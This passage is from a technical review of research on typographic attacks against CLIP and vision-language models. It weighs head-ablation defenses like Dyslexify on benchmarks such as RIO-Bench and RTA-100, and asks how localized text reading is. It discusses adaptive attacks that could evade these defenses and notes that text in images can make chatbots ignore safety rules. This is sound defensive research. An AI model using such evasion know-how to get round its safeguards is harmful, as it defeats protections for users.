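The search usually stops well before trying every head. The method in *Label-Free Localization* runs each picture through the encoder once to collect activations, then trains the dictionaries on them. Training takes 30 rounds, each on a random tenth of ImageNet's training pictures. It needs no class labels, but it is much more work than scoring random directions.

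Dyslexify also needs relatively little memory. It ran on all five models with a 24-gigabyte graphics card, even though the largest have over a billion parameters. Hufe and colleagues report that Defense-Prefix ran out of memory on models larger than L, but this must apply only to the 24-gigabyte card, because they also trained Defense-Prefix on H with a larger card.

Unlike a fixed ablation, gating requires an extra matrix-vector product and length calculation per selected head for each picture. This adds little computation compared with the rest of the encoder.

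### Models that use the patch tokens

Dyslexify does not change the patch tokens, which many vision-language models, such as LLaVA, pass to a language model. The language model can therefore still receive a misleading word written in the image. Hufe and colleagues note the same limitation for IP-Adapter, a tool that lets image generators take a picture as part of the prompt. They did not test either kind of system.

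The Virginia researchers adapted the intervention to vision-language models by setting the selected heads' outputs to zero for all tokens. They could not move attention onto the class token because many of these models don't have one. Its absence also complicates the selection of heads. Liu and colleagues computed text attribution for the first patch token, in the top left corner, assuming that it collects information about the whole picture. Earlier research had found that vision transformers reuse some uninformative patches this way, but the first patch isn't necessarily one of them.

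The researchers worked with three families of models, Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5. Each has its own image encoder, so they had to select new heads for every model. Gemma 3, for example, uses SigLIP, which was trained on images and captions much as CLIP was.

### The RIO-Bench test

The researchers used RIO-Bench for the test. *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) introduced this benchmark to measure whether a model can read text when it matters and ignore it when it doesn't. Its photographs already contain writing, and each comes with one question about an object and one about the text. Each question is asked with and without a misleading word added to the photograph. The added word never covers the original writing.

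In the multiple-choice version, the object question offers four options, and the added word names one of the wrong ones. The question is harder when that option is more closely related to the right answer. For a picture of a traffic sign, "boy" would make the question easy, "house" medium and "fire hydrant" hard. The validation set has 3,166 photographs at each level, and random guessing would score 25%.

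The next table shows accuracy without an attack, average accuracy over the three attack levels, and how much switching off the selected heads raised that average. All gains are in percentage points:

| Model | No attack | Under attack | Gain, random directions | Gain, per-head dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | not reported | 63.0% | +1.0 | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 94.9% | 70.1% | +1.6 | +1.8 |
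| Qwen3-VL 30B | 83.7% | 65.0% | +1.1 | +1.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 93.7% | 44.4% | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.6% | 48.2% | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 92.0% | 46.2% | not tested | −0.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 95.3% | 58.2% | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 92.0% | 53.1% | 0.0 | +0.1 |

Switching off heads gains between 1 and 2 points for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, and about zero for InternVL3.5. Liu and colleagues' abstract calls the improvement substantial, while the later *Label-Free Localization*, by the same six researchers, calls it modest. "Modest" is more accurate, because misleading words lowered Gemma 3 12B's score by about 46 points and switching off heads recovered less than 2 of them, or roughly 3%. In CLIP, Dyslexify recovered 60% to 73% of the loss on ImageNet-100-typo.

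The intervention did little harm to accuracy on object questions when there was no attack. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.6 points. Neither paper reports results for RIO-Bench's questions about text, so the two papers don't show how the intervention affects reading in these models.

### Gating and random heads in the larger models

The researchers also tried gating on one model from each family. This table gives the number of correct answers to the 9,498 attacked questions:

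| Model | Unmodified | Heads always off | Heads gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4,621 | 4,693 | 4,725 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 6,659 | 6,844 | 6,802 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 5,532 | 5,528 | 5,532 |

Gating did slightly better than a fixed ablation on Gemma, though the difference could be chance, and slightly worse on Qwen. Both clearly improved Qwen's answers. The significance tests overstate the certainty of the results because they treat the three attacked copies of each photograph as independent, but the p-value for gating on Qwen is below 10⁻¹³, so that improvement is still unlikely to be chance.

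On InternVL, the gate switched off an average of 1.8 of the nine selected heads per picture without changing the overall result. The selection was also unstable. When the researchers trained the dictionaries a second time, the two sets of selected heads overlapped fully at the shallowest selected layer but only 25% at the deepest. For Gemma and Qwen, the two selections differed by at most one head. The method may therefore have failed to find InternVL's text-reading heads, or the model's reading may not depend on a few heads.

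A gain can also occur without the right heads. For Gemma 3 12B, the researchers compared the selected heads with an equal number of random heads from the same layers:

| Questions | Unmodified | Selected heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.8% | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Easy attack | 50.7% | 51.7% | 51.8% |
| Medium attack | 48.6% | 49.7% | 49.6% |
| Hard attack | 46.7% | 46.9% | 46.0% |

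Zeroing random heads helped just as much on the easy and medium levels, so most of the improvement there can't be due to the choice of heads. Perhaps zeroing almost any small set of heads blurs details that matter more for reading than for recognizing objects.

On the hard level, the model gave 28 more correct answers with the selected heads off than with the random heads off. Only eight of those were an improvement over the unmodified model. The other 20 arose because switching off the random heads made the model worse. The comparison used only one random set for each level, and another set might have done better or worse, so the researchers don't claim that their selection beats random heads in vision-language models. They report no such comparison for Qwen, so its larger and more consistent gain could also have little to do with which heads they chose.

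### When the question decides whether text matters

A fixed ablation is also a problem in a chatbot, where someone may ask what object is in a picture and then what a sign in it says. In models such as LLaVA, the image encoder processes the picture without seeing the question, so it can't ignore text for the first question and read it for the second. Switching off heads in the encoder affects both answers.

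Waseda and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could teach a model to make this distinction. They trained each model on 16,000 examples from RIO-Bench. One version saw only attacked object questions, for which ignoring the added word is enough. The other saw equal numbers of attacked object questions and attacked text questions. For Qwen3-VL, the results were:

| Training | Objects, attacked | Text, no attack | Text, attacked |
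|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| Object questions only | 98.7% | 68.5% | 60.9% |
| Object and text questions | 98.7% | 84.1% | 85.1% |

Training on object questions alone made the model robust to misleading words but lowered its score on ordinary text questions by 15.5 points. Training on both kinds of question made it robust without that loss.

The scores near 99% probably overstate the robustness, because training and testing used the same question format and style of attack. After training on object questions, accuracy was 97.9% on clean pictures but 99.5% under hard attacks. The added word always names a wrong option, so the model may have learned to rule out whichever option is written on the picture instead of ignoring the text.

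Waseda and colleagues also trained parts of two models separately, using both kinds of question. Training only the language model of Qwen2.5-VL raised accuracy on attacked object questions from 65.9% to 98.5%, while training only its image encoder lowered it to 62.3%. In LLaVA-1.5, training only the encoder raised accuracy on attacked object questions from 73.7% to 83.8% but lowered accuracy on text questions without an attack from 49.5% to 41.7%. Training only the language model raised both, to 97.8% and 50.5%. These experiments adjusted weights rather than switching off heads, but they suggest that the language model is a better place than the image encoder to decide whether text matters.

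### Attacks that adapt to the defense

The tests so far use misleading words chosen without knowledge of the defense. Security researchers normally also test adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around a particular defense. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this standard but call such tests infeasible for Dyslexify. They argue that typographic attacks are non-differentiable, so an attacker can't use gradients to optimize them against the defended model.

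This argument rules out only one way of searching for attacks. A tester can still adapt by comparing the model's answers to different texts, which requires no gradients. OpenAI's researchers selected effective attack words in 2021 by searching through class names. Hufe and colleagues warn that attackers might use knowledge of the text-reading heads to strengthen attacks on ordinary CLIP models.

*Label-Free Localization* is more cautious. It describes its method as a fixed defense tested against a fixed family of attacks, and names some kinds of text that might fall outside that family, including heavily distorted lettering and handwriting. An attack might also work through heads that the method did not select. The caution about handwriting is somewhat excessive, since three of the paper's own test sets consist largely of photographs with handwritten notes or tags. The selected heads respond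 to scrambled letters much as they do to real words, so changing the wording alone probably won't evade the defense. There is no evidence either way for the other kinds of text.

Even without a new kind of text, average accuracy on a fixed test set can overstate security against a persistent attacker. With Liu and colleagues' defense, H/14 still gave the written word as its answer for 14.4% of RTA-100 images. If ten attempts each had that chance of success and were independent, at least one would succeed with a probability of

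1 − (1 − 0.144)¹⁰ ≈ 0.79

Attempts on the same object would not be independent, so the true figure could be much lower. But the published tests use one fixed set of attacked pictures, so they don't measure how often a defense holds when the attacker can keep trying.

The tests also cover only attacks meant to make a model name the wrong object. Hufe and colleagues mention that text in images can also get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, which they give as another reason to study these attacks. No one has tested Dyslexify or the Virginia methods against that use.

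## How localized the reading is

Researchers who call CLIP's reading localized can mean that a few attention heads carry written words to the class token, that those heads do little else, or that the ability to read is located in them. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, ten heads could carry every word to the class token while earlier layers do all the recognizing. Switching those heads off would weaken typographic attacks just as much as if they recognized the words themselves.

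### How many heads carry the word

The best evidence on the number of heads comes from H/14, where Liu and colleagues varied the threshold for selecting heads. Each larger set contains the smaller ones. On RTA-100, the results were:

| Heads switched off | Object accuracy | Text confusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 53.4% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 66.5% | 27.1% |
| 15 | 76.3% | 15.4% |
| 24 | 75.9% | 14.0% |

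Switching off the first four heads, less than 1% of the model's 512, lowers the text confusion rate by an average of 3.7 points per head. The reduction is 1.1 points per head for the next 11 and less than 0.2 for the last nine.

The effect levels off before the confusion is gone. With 24 heads off, H/14 still gives the written word as its answer a third as often as the unmodified model. Almost none of these answers can be coincidences, because the model has about 100 labels to choose from. Across all five models in Liu and colleagues' main results, between 34% (H/14) and 54% (L/14) of the original confusion remains on RTA-100, and between 22% and 37% remains on IN-100-Text. The word's remaining influence must reach the class token through heads that the method did not select, in the late layers or before them.

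The number of selected heads is partly a product of the search. The first version of Dyslexify added heads in order of their typographic attention score until clean accuracy had fallen by one point. It had no rule for skipping heads that didn't help. Hufe and colleagues later added that rule, and the sets changed considerably. The table also gives object accuracy on ImageNet-100-typo:

| Model | Heads, first version | Accuracy | Heads, current version | Accuracy |
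|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 | 66.5% | 8 | 66.8% |
| L | 13 | 65.5% | 29 | 72.2% |
| H | 30 | 72.3% | 24 | 75.3% |
| g | 27 | 64.6% | 29 | 68.8% |
| bigG | 59 | 77.4% | 26 | 78.6% |

For bigG, the newer search found a set of heads less than half as large that protects slightly better, so many of the original 59 were unnecessary. In L, the first search stopped too early. "A small number of heads" fairly describes both versions, but neither shows how many heads in a model read text.

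### Random sets of heads

Switching off some heads might help against attacks no matter which heads are chosen. This is worth checking because *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* ablated each of the 144 heads of a B-size CLIP in turn and found that removing a single one could raise recall in an image retrieval task by up to 1.2%, with no attack involved.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* includes the necessary control. For each model, the researchers drew 20 random sets from the same late layers, each as large as the set chosen by Clarity Score, and suppressed them in the same way. The table gives changes in object accuracy in percentage points, first on the attacked images of IN-100-Text and then on clean ImageNet-100 images:

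| Model | Attacked: chosen heads | Attacked: random, average | Attacked: random, range | Clean: chosen heads | Clean: random, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | −35.9 to +11.8 | −0.4 | −11.6 |
| L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | −45.3 to +11.7 | −0.3 | −8.2 |
| H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | −14.1 to +16.5 | −0.5 | −4.3 |
| g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | −19.5 to +16.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | −45.6 to +12.6 | −3.3 | −8.9 |

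The chosen heads beat all 20 random sets in each of the five models. If the chosen set were just another random draw, the probability of this would be 1 in 21 for any one model and about 1 in 4 million for all five. So the choice of heads matters in CLIP, whereas the single random comparison in Gemma 3 did not settle whether it matters in vision-language models.

In bigG/14, however, the best random set came within 0.2 points of the chosen one. The Clarity Score seems to have been a poor way to choose heads in this model, since switching off the heads that the same study chose by text attribution gained 18.0 points and lost only 0.7 points on clean images. The two selections may differ in size, so this comparison is less strict than the one with random sets.

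Some random sets did well, probably because they included text-reading heads. The researchers drew these sets from all late heads, including the chosen ones. In H/14, for example, a random set of 15 of the 96 late heads has a 50% chance of containing at least one of any four given heads.

Some of the damage in the control, which switches off random sets of heads, might come from how the heads are switched off and not from the loss of information about objects. Moving all attention onto the class token may return a text-reading head to its usual state for a picture without writing. In a head that normally attends to objects, the same change could produce an output that later layers rarely received in training. Replacing each head's output with its average would be a fairer comparison, but the study doesn't include that test.

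### What else the heads do

The clean-accuracy columns are the best evidence that the chosen heads do little besides read text. Suppressing a random set of late heads lowers clean accuracy by 4 to 12 points on average, and the worst set in B/16 lowered it by 62. Suppressing the chosen heads lowers it by less than one point in four of the five models, so they contribute much less to naming objects than the typical late head does.

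But accuracy after ablation has been tested only on ImageNet-100 and on pictures of food, aircraft and skin lesions. Basile and colleagues found that the heads most useful for recognizing digits overlapped with those for traffic signs, but no study has tested traffic-sign recognition after switching off text-reading heads. Dyslexify removes only what a head adds to the class token. If the head also does something else at the patch tokens, it can continue to do it, and clean accuracy won't show how much that matters.

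The strips that the Virginia researchers added along the edge of their scoring pictures show more directly what the heads respond to. The table gives the rank correlation between the text attribution ranking for each kind of strip and the effect of suppressing single heads:

| Content along the edge | B/16 | H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| real words | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| scrambled letters | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| texture | 0.37 | at most 0.18 |
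| solid color or blank | about 0.55 | at most 0.18 |

Scores from scrambled letters predict the effects at least as well as scores from real words, as expected if the score reflects how writing looks. The two sets of scores rank the heads less similarly in H/14 (rank correlation 0.79) than in B/16 (0.98), so the larger model may be somewhat sensitive to real words.

In B/16, the text-reading heads overlap with heads that respond to borders in general, so "text-reading" may be too narrow a name for some of them. But suppressing them also helps with neon signs and billboards inside a scene, which suggests that they carry information about words too. The lower correlation for texture is hard to interpret, because a rank correlation across only 24 heads has a sampling error of about 0.2.

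### Different heads for different words

These heads must do more than detect the presence of writing, because suppressing them makes CLIP less likely to name the particular word in the picture. The scrambled-letter result doesn't contradict this. The ranking averages over all of a head's features and over many words, so it wouldn't show differences between words even if the head's output reflected them.

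The features inside the heads are quite specific. In the test with 100 added words, most text features in the last layer of B/16 had the same word on at least half of their top images. In the last six layers of H/14, the share ranged from 49% to 78%. These heads seem to attend to anything that looks like writing and then copy information that depends on the word.

The failure to locate writing with one average direction per head supports this, because if a head signaled only the presence of writing, a single direction should work for most words. The average directions had ROC-AUCs between 0.37 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.74 to 0.92 for the directions of individual features.

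It is unclear whether the features represent spelling or meaning. The feature that responds to both "Tamron" and "Tabor" suggests spelling. A better test would compare responses to a word, its synonyms and similarly spelled words, as OpenAI's researchers did for whole layers of a ResNet.

There are also differences between heads. In *Label-Free Localization*, the strongest features of two heads led back to different words in the pictures of the boar and the melon, which B/16 misclassified before the intervention and classified correctly afterwards:

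| Head | "cauliflower" on a neon sign | "pot" on a sticky note |
|---|---|---|
| layer 10, head 7 | traced to the word | did not cover the word |
| layer 11, head 11 | covered the word only partly | traced to the word |

The researchers see this as a division of labor among the heads. The example is consistent with that, but the two pictures differ in lettering, position and background as well as in the word. Head 7 might specialize in glowing letters or long words rather than a particular vocabulary. Separating these possibilities would require testing many words in the same style and place, then the same word in many styles.

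The rankings may predict the effects of single heads so imperfectly partly because different heads read different words. If one head handles "pot" and another "cauliflower", suppressing either one would repair only some of the attacked images, so its average effect would look small. This specialization would also explain why protecting against a varied set of words requires suppressing more than a handful of heads.

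### Where the word is recognized

An attention head can do only part of the work of reading. It takes a weighted average of its input tokens, after multiplying each by a fixed matrix. Suppose a sign reads "stop", each letter fills one patch, and each patch token represents only its own letter. A head that attends equally to the four patches adds

¼ · W(s + t + o + p)

to the class token. It would add exactly the same vector for "pots", "spot" and "tops". Adding a separate vector for each position to the patch tokens doesn't help, because the sum of the four position vectors is also the same for every order.

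The model could get around this in two ways. Earlier layers could combine the letters at the patches, so that the head copies information about a whole word. Or several heads could each favor a different position, and a later MLP block could combine the letters at the class token. Either way, recognizing the word requires components other than the heads that carry it. The word-specific features inside single heads make the first possibility more likely, though a few letters may be enough to tell 100 words apart.

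Dyslexify leaves much of this work intact, because the patches keep whatever information they have about the word. Qwen3-VL, which has a different encoder, can use information of this kind directly. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) reports that its image tokens already encode linguistic information when they enter the language model, where certain attention heads can turn it into words.

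Some information about the word still reaches CLIP's class token after Dyslexify. The models picked the right word out of 50 in a quarter to just over half of the IIIT5K pictures, compared with 2% by guessing. This test probably understates how much information remains, because it counts only information that moves the image vector toward the right caption.

A word probe could detect any information about the word that remains in the class token after the heads are switched off. Hufe and colleagues' probe exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer of the intact models. They did not report running it again after the ablation, and neither Virginia paper reports a word probe, so it is unknown how much information remains.

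Such a test would have to train a new probe, because the old one could fail if the information had only moved to other directions. If the new probe's accuracy also fell to 1%, which is chance for 100 words, the selected heads would be the only route by which the word reaches the class token in a form that a linear probe can read. If accuracy stayed near 99%, the ablation would have removed the word's influence on the answer, but a linear probe could still read the word from the class token. The test should use more than 100 words, because even a weak trace might be enough to tell so few apart.

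If CLIP can still read a word after some heads are switched off, other heads may have started carrying the word only after the ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports a similar partial compensation in language models. When one attention layer was switched off, a later one substantially increased its effect on the output, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training and might otherwise have taught the models to compensate.

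Nobody has tested whether other heads compensate when CLIP's text-reading heads are ablated, but Gandelsman and colleagues saw similar compensation when they replaced neuron activations in CLIP with their averages. If other heads do compensate, ablation understates how much the selected heads contribute in the intact model. Compensation would also show that the remaining heads can help read text when necessary, which counts against strict localization.

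### What counts as a late head

Both lines of research place the heads late in the encoder, but they mean different things by it. Hufe and colleagues scored every layer and found high-scoring heads throughout the second half, with the highest in layer 6 of the B-size model. The Virginia researchers selected heads only from the last fifth of the layers:

| Model | Layers | Layers searched | Heads searched |
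|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 12 | last 2 | 24 of 144 |
| L/14 | 24 | last 4 | 64 of 384 |
| H/14 | 32 | last 6 | 96 of 512 |
| g/14 | 40 | last 8 | 128 of 640 |
| bigG/14 | 48 | last 9 | 144 of 768 |

A search limited to late heads can find important ones among them, but can't show that earlier heads are unimportant. Liu and colleagues justify the limit by citing Gandelsman and colleagues, who found that late heads contribute most of the information that distinguishes object classes. But that finding covers only direct contributions to the image vector, and an earlier head could affect reading indirectly, through later heads.

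*Label-Free Localization* gives a further reason to study late heads, based on centered kernel alignment. This measure compares two sets of vectors for the same images, and is high when images with similar vectors in one set also have similar vectors in the other. In the last fifth of the layers, the outputs of heads in the same layer become less similar to one another and more similar to the final image vector. The second trend is partly inevitable, as the paper notes, because the final vector is a sum that includes these outputs. The first trend is a good reason to study late heads separately, but it isn't specific to text in images.

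The Virginia researchers' own measurements suggest that text-reading heads also occur earlier. Liu and colleagues plotted text attribution scores for the second half of B/16 and found high-scoring heads spread fairly evenly over the layers. In H/14, they found a gap from layer 22 to layer 26, and the search begins at layer 26, so it leaves out any high-scoring heads before the gap. In the later study, Clarity Scores and text attribution scores started to agree consistently around the middle of the encoder, well before the last fifth.

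How much these earlier heads matter is an open question. In the B-size model, Dyslexify, which can use heads from any layer, raised accuracy on RTA-100 to 68.3%, and the search of the last two layers raised it to nearly the same level, 68.7%. The earlier heads may contribute little to the final answer. Or both sets may belong to one chain, for example if the output of an earlier head influences where later heads attend, in which case switching off both sets would help no more than switching off one. If they are separate routes, switching off both should remove some of the confusion that remains when only one is off. Neither research group has reported this experiment, which would require little beyond the two published methods.

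### How stable the selection is

The Virginia researchers trained three sets of dictionaries for B/16 with different random seeds, and all three led to the same selected heads. The claim of localization would be hard to defend if the heads changed with every run. The study reports no such retraining for the four larger CLIP models.

The ranking of heads also depends little on the choice of images. The researchers ranked the heads of B/16 and H/14 using three random samples of ImageNet images. With 1,000 images per sample, the correlation between any two rankings of the same model was at least 0.90, and with 25,000 it was at least 0.995.

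Selection with random directions is less stable in larger models. Over four seeds, bigG/14 averaged 75.0% accuracy on the PAINT photographs, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so the 79.6% in Liu and colleagues' main results comes from a favorable run. On the larger RTA-100 set, the standard deviation was 0.2 points.

A score that ranks the heads the same way every time measures something real about the encoder, but this doesn't show that reading is concentrated in the top-ranked heads. A precise measurement would give a stable ranking even if all heads contributed to reading and differed only slightly. Agreement between different methods is more informative, but it is weaker than the stability of a single score. In bigG/14, the Clarity Score and text attribution must have selected different heads, because their results differed so much. Averaging the two scores gave about the same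 gain as the better score alone in B/16 and a slightly larger gain in H/14.

### A reading circuit or a bottleneck

Researchers describe the localization differently. Liu and colleagues write of a "typographic reading circuit" and assume that the vulnerability is localized in it. Hufe and colleagues conclude that a few heads in the later layers make the attacks effective. *Label-Free Localization* attributes the vulnerability to a localized entanglement of writing and objects, but when it introduces gating, it calls the attention head a bottleneck through which written content reaches the class token.

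"Bottleneck" fits the evidence better. Even if CLIP uses many layers to read text, the resulting information has to pass through some attention heads to reach the class token. The experiments show that a fairly small group of heads carries much of this information and that CLIP mostly doesn't need these heads to name objects. They do not show that the heads recognize the words, and the way attention is computed suggests that the heads can't do so alone.

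CLIP can still read some text, and text still confuses it to some extent, after the bottleneck is switched off, so even the bottleneck doesn't account for all of the reading. Writing and objects can be separated in CLIP's output, but this doesn't show how localized the reading is, since many heads could contribute to the same output direction for text.

The narrower claim that the vulnerability is localized has better support than the claim that reading is localized. An attack succeeds only if the word changes the final image vector, and blocking a few heads often prevents that. Locating the reading itself would require following the word through the patch tokens. In the B-size model, a word probe on the patch tokens just before layer 6 would test whether the encoder has already recognized the word when the highest-scoring head first attends to it.
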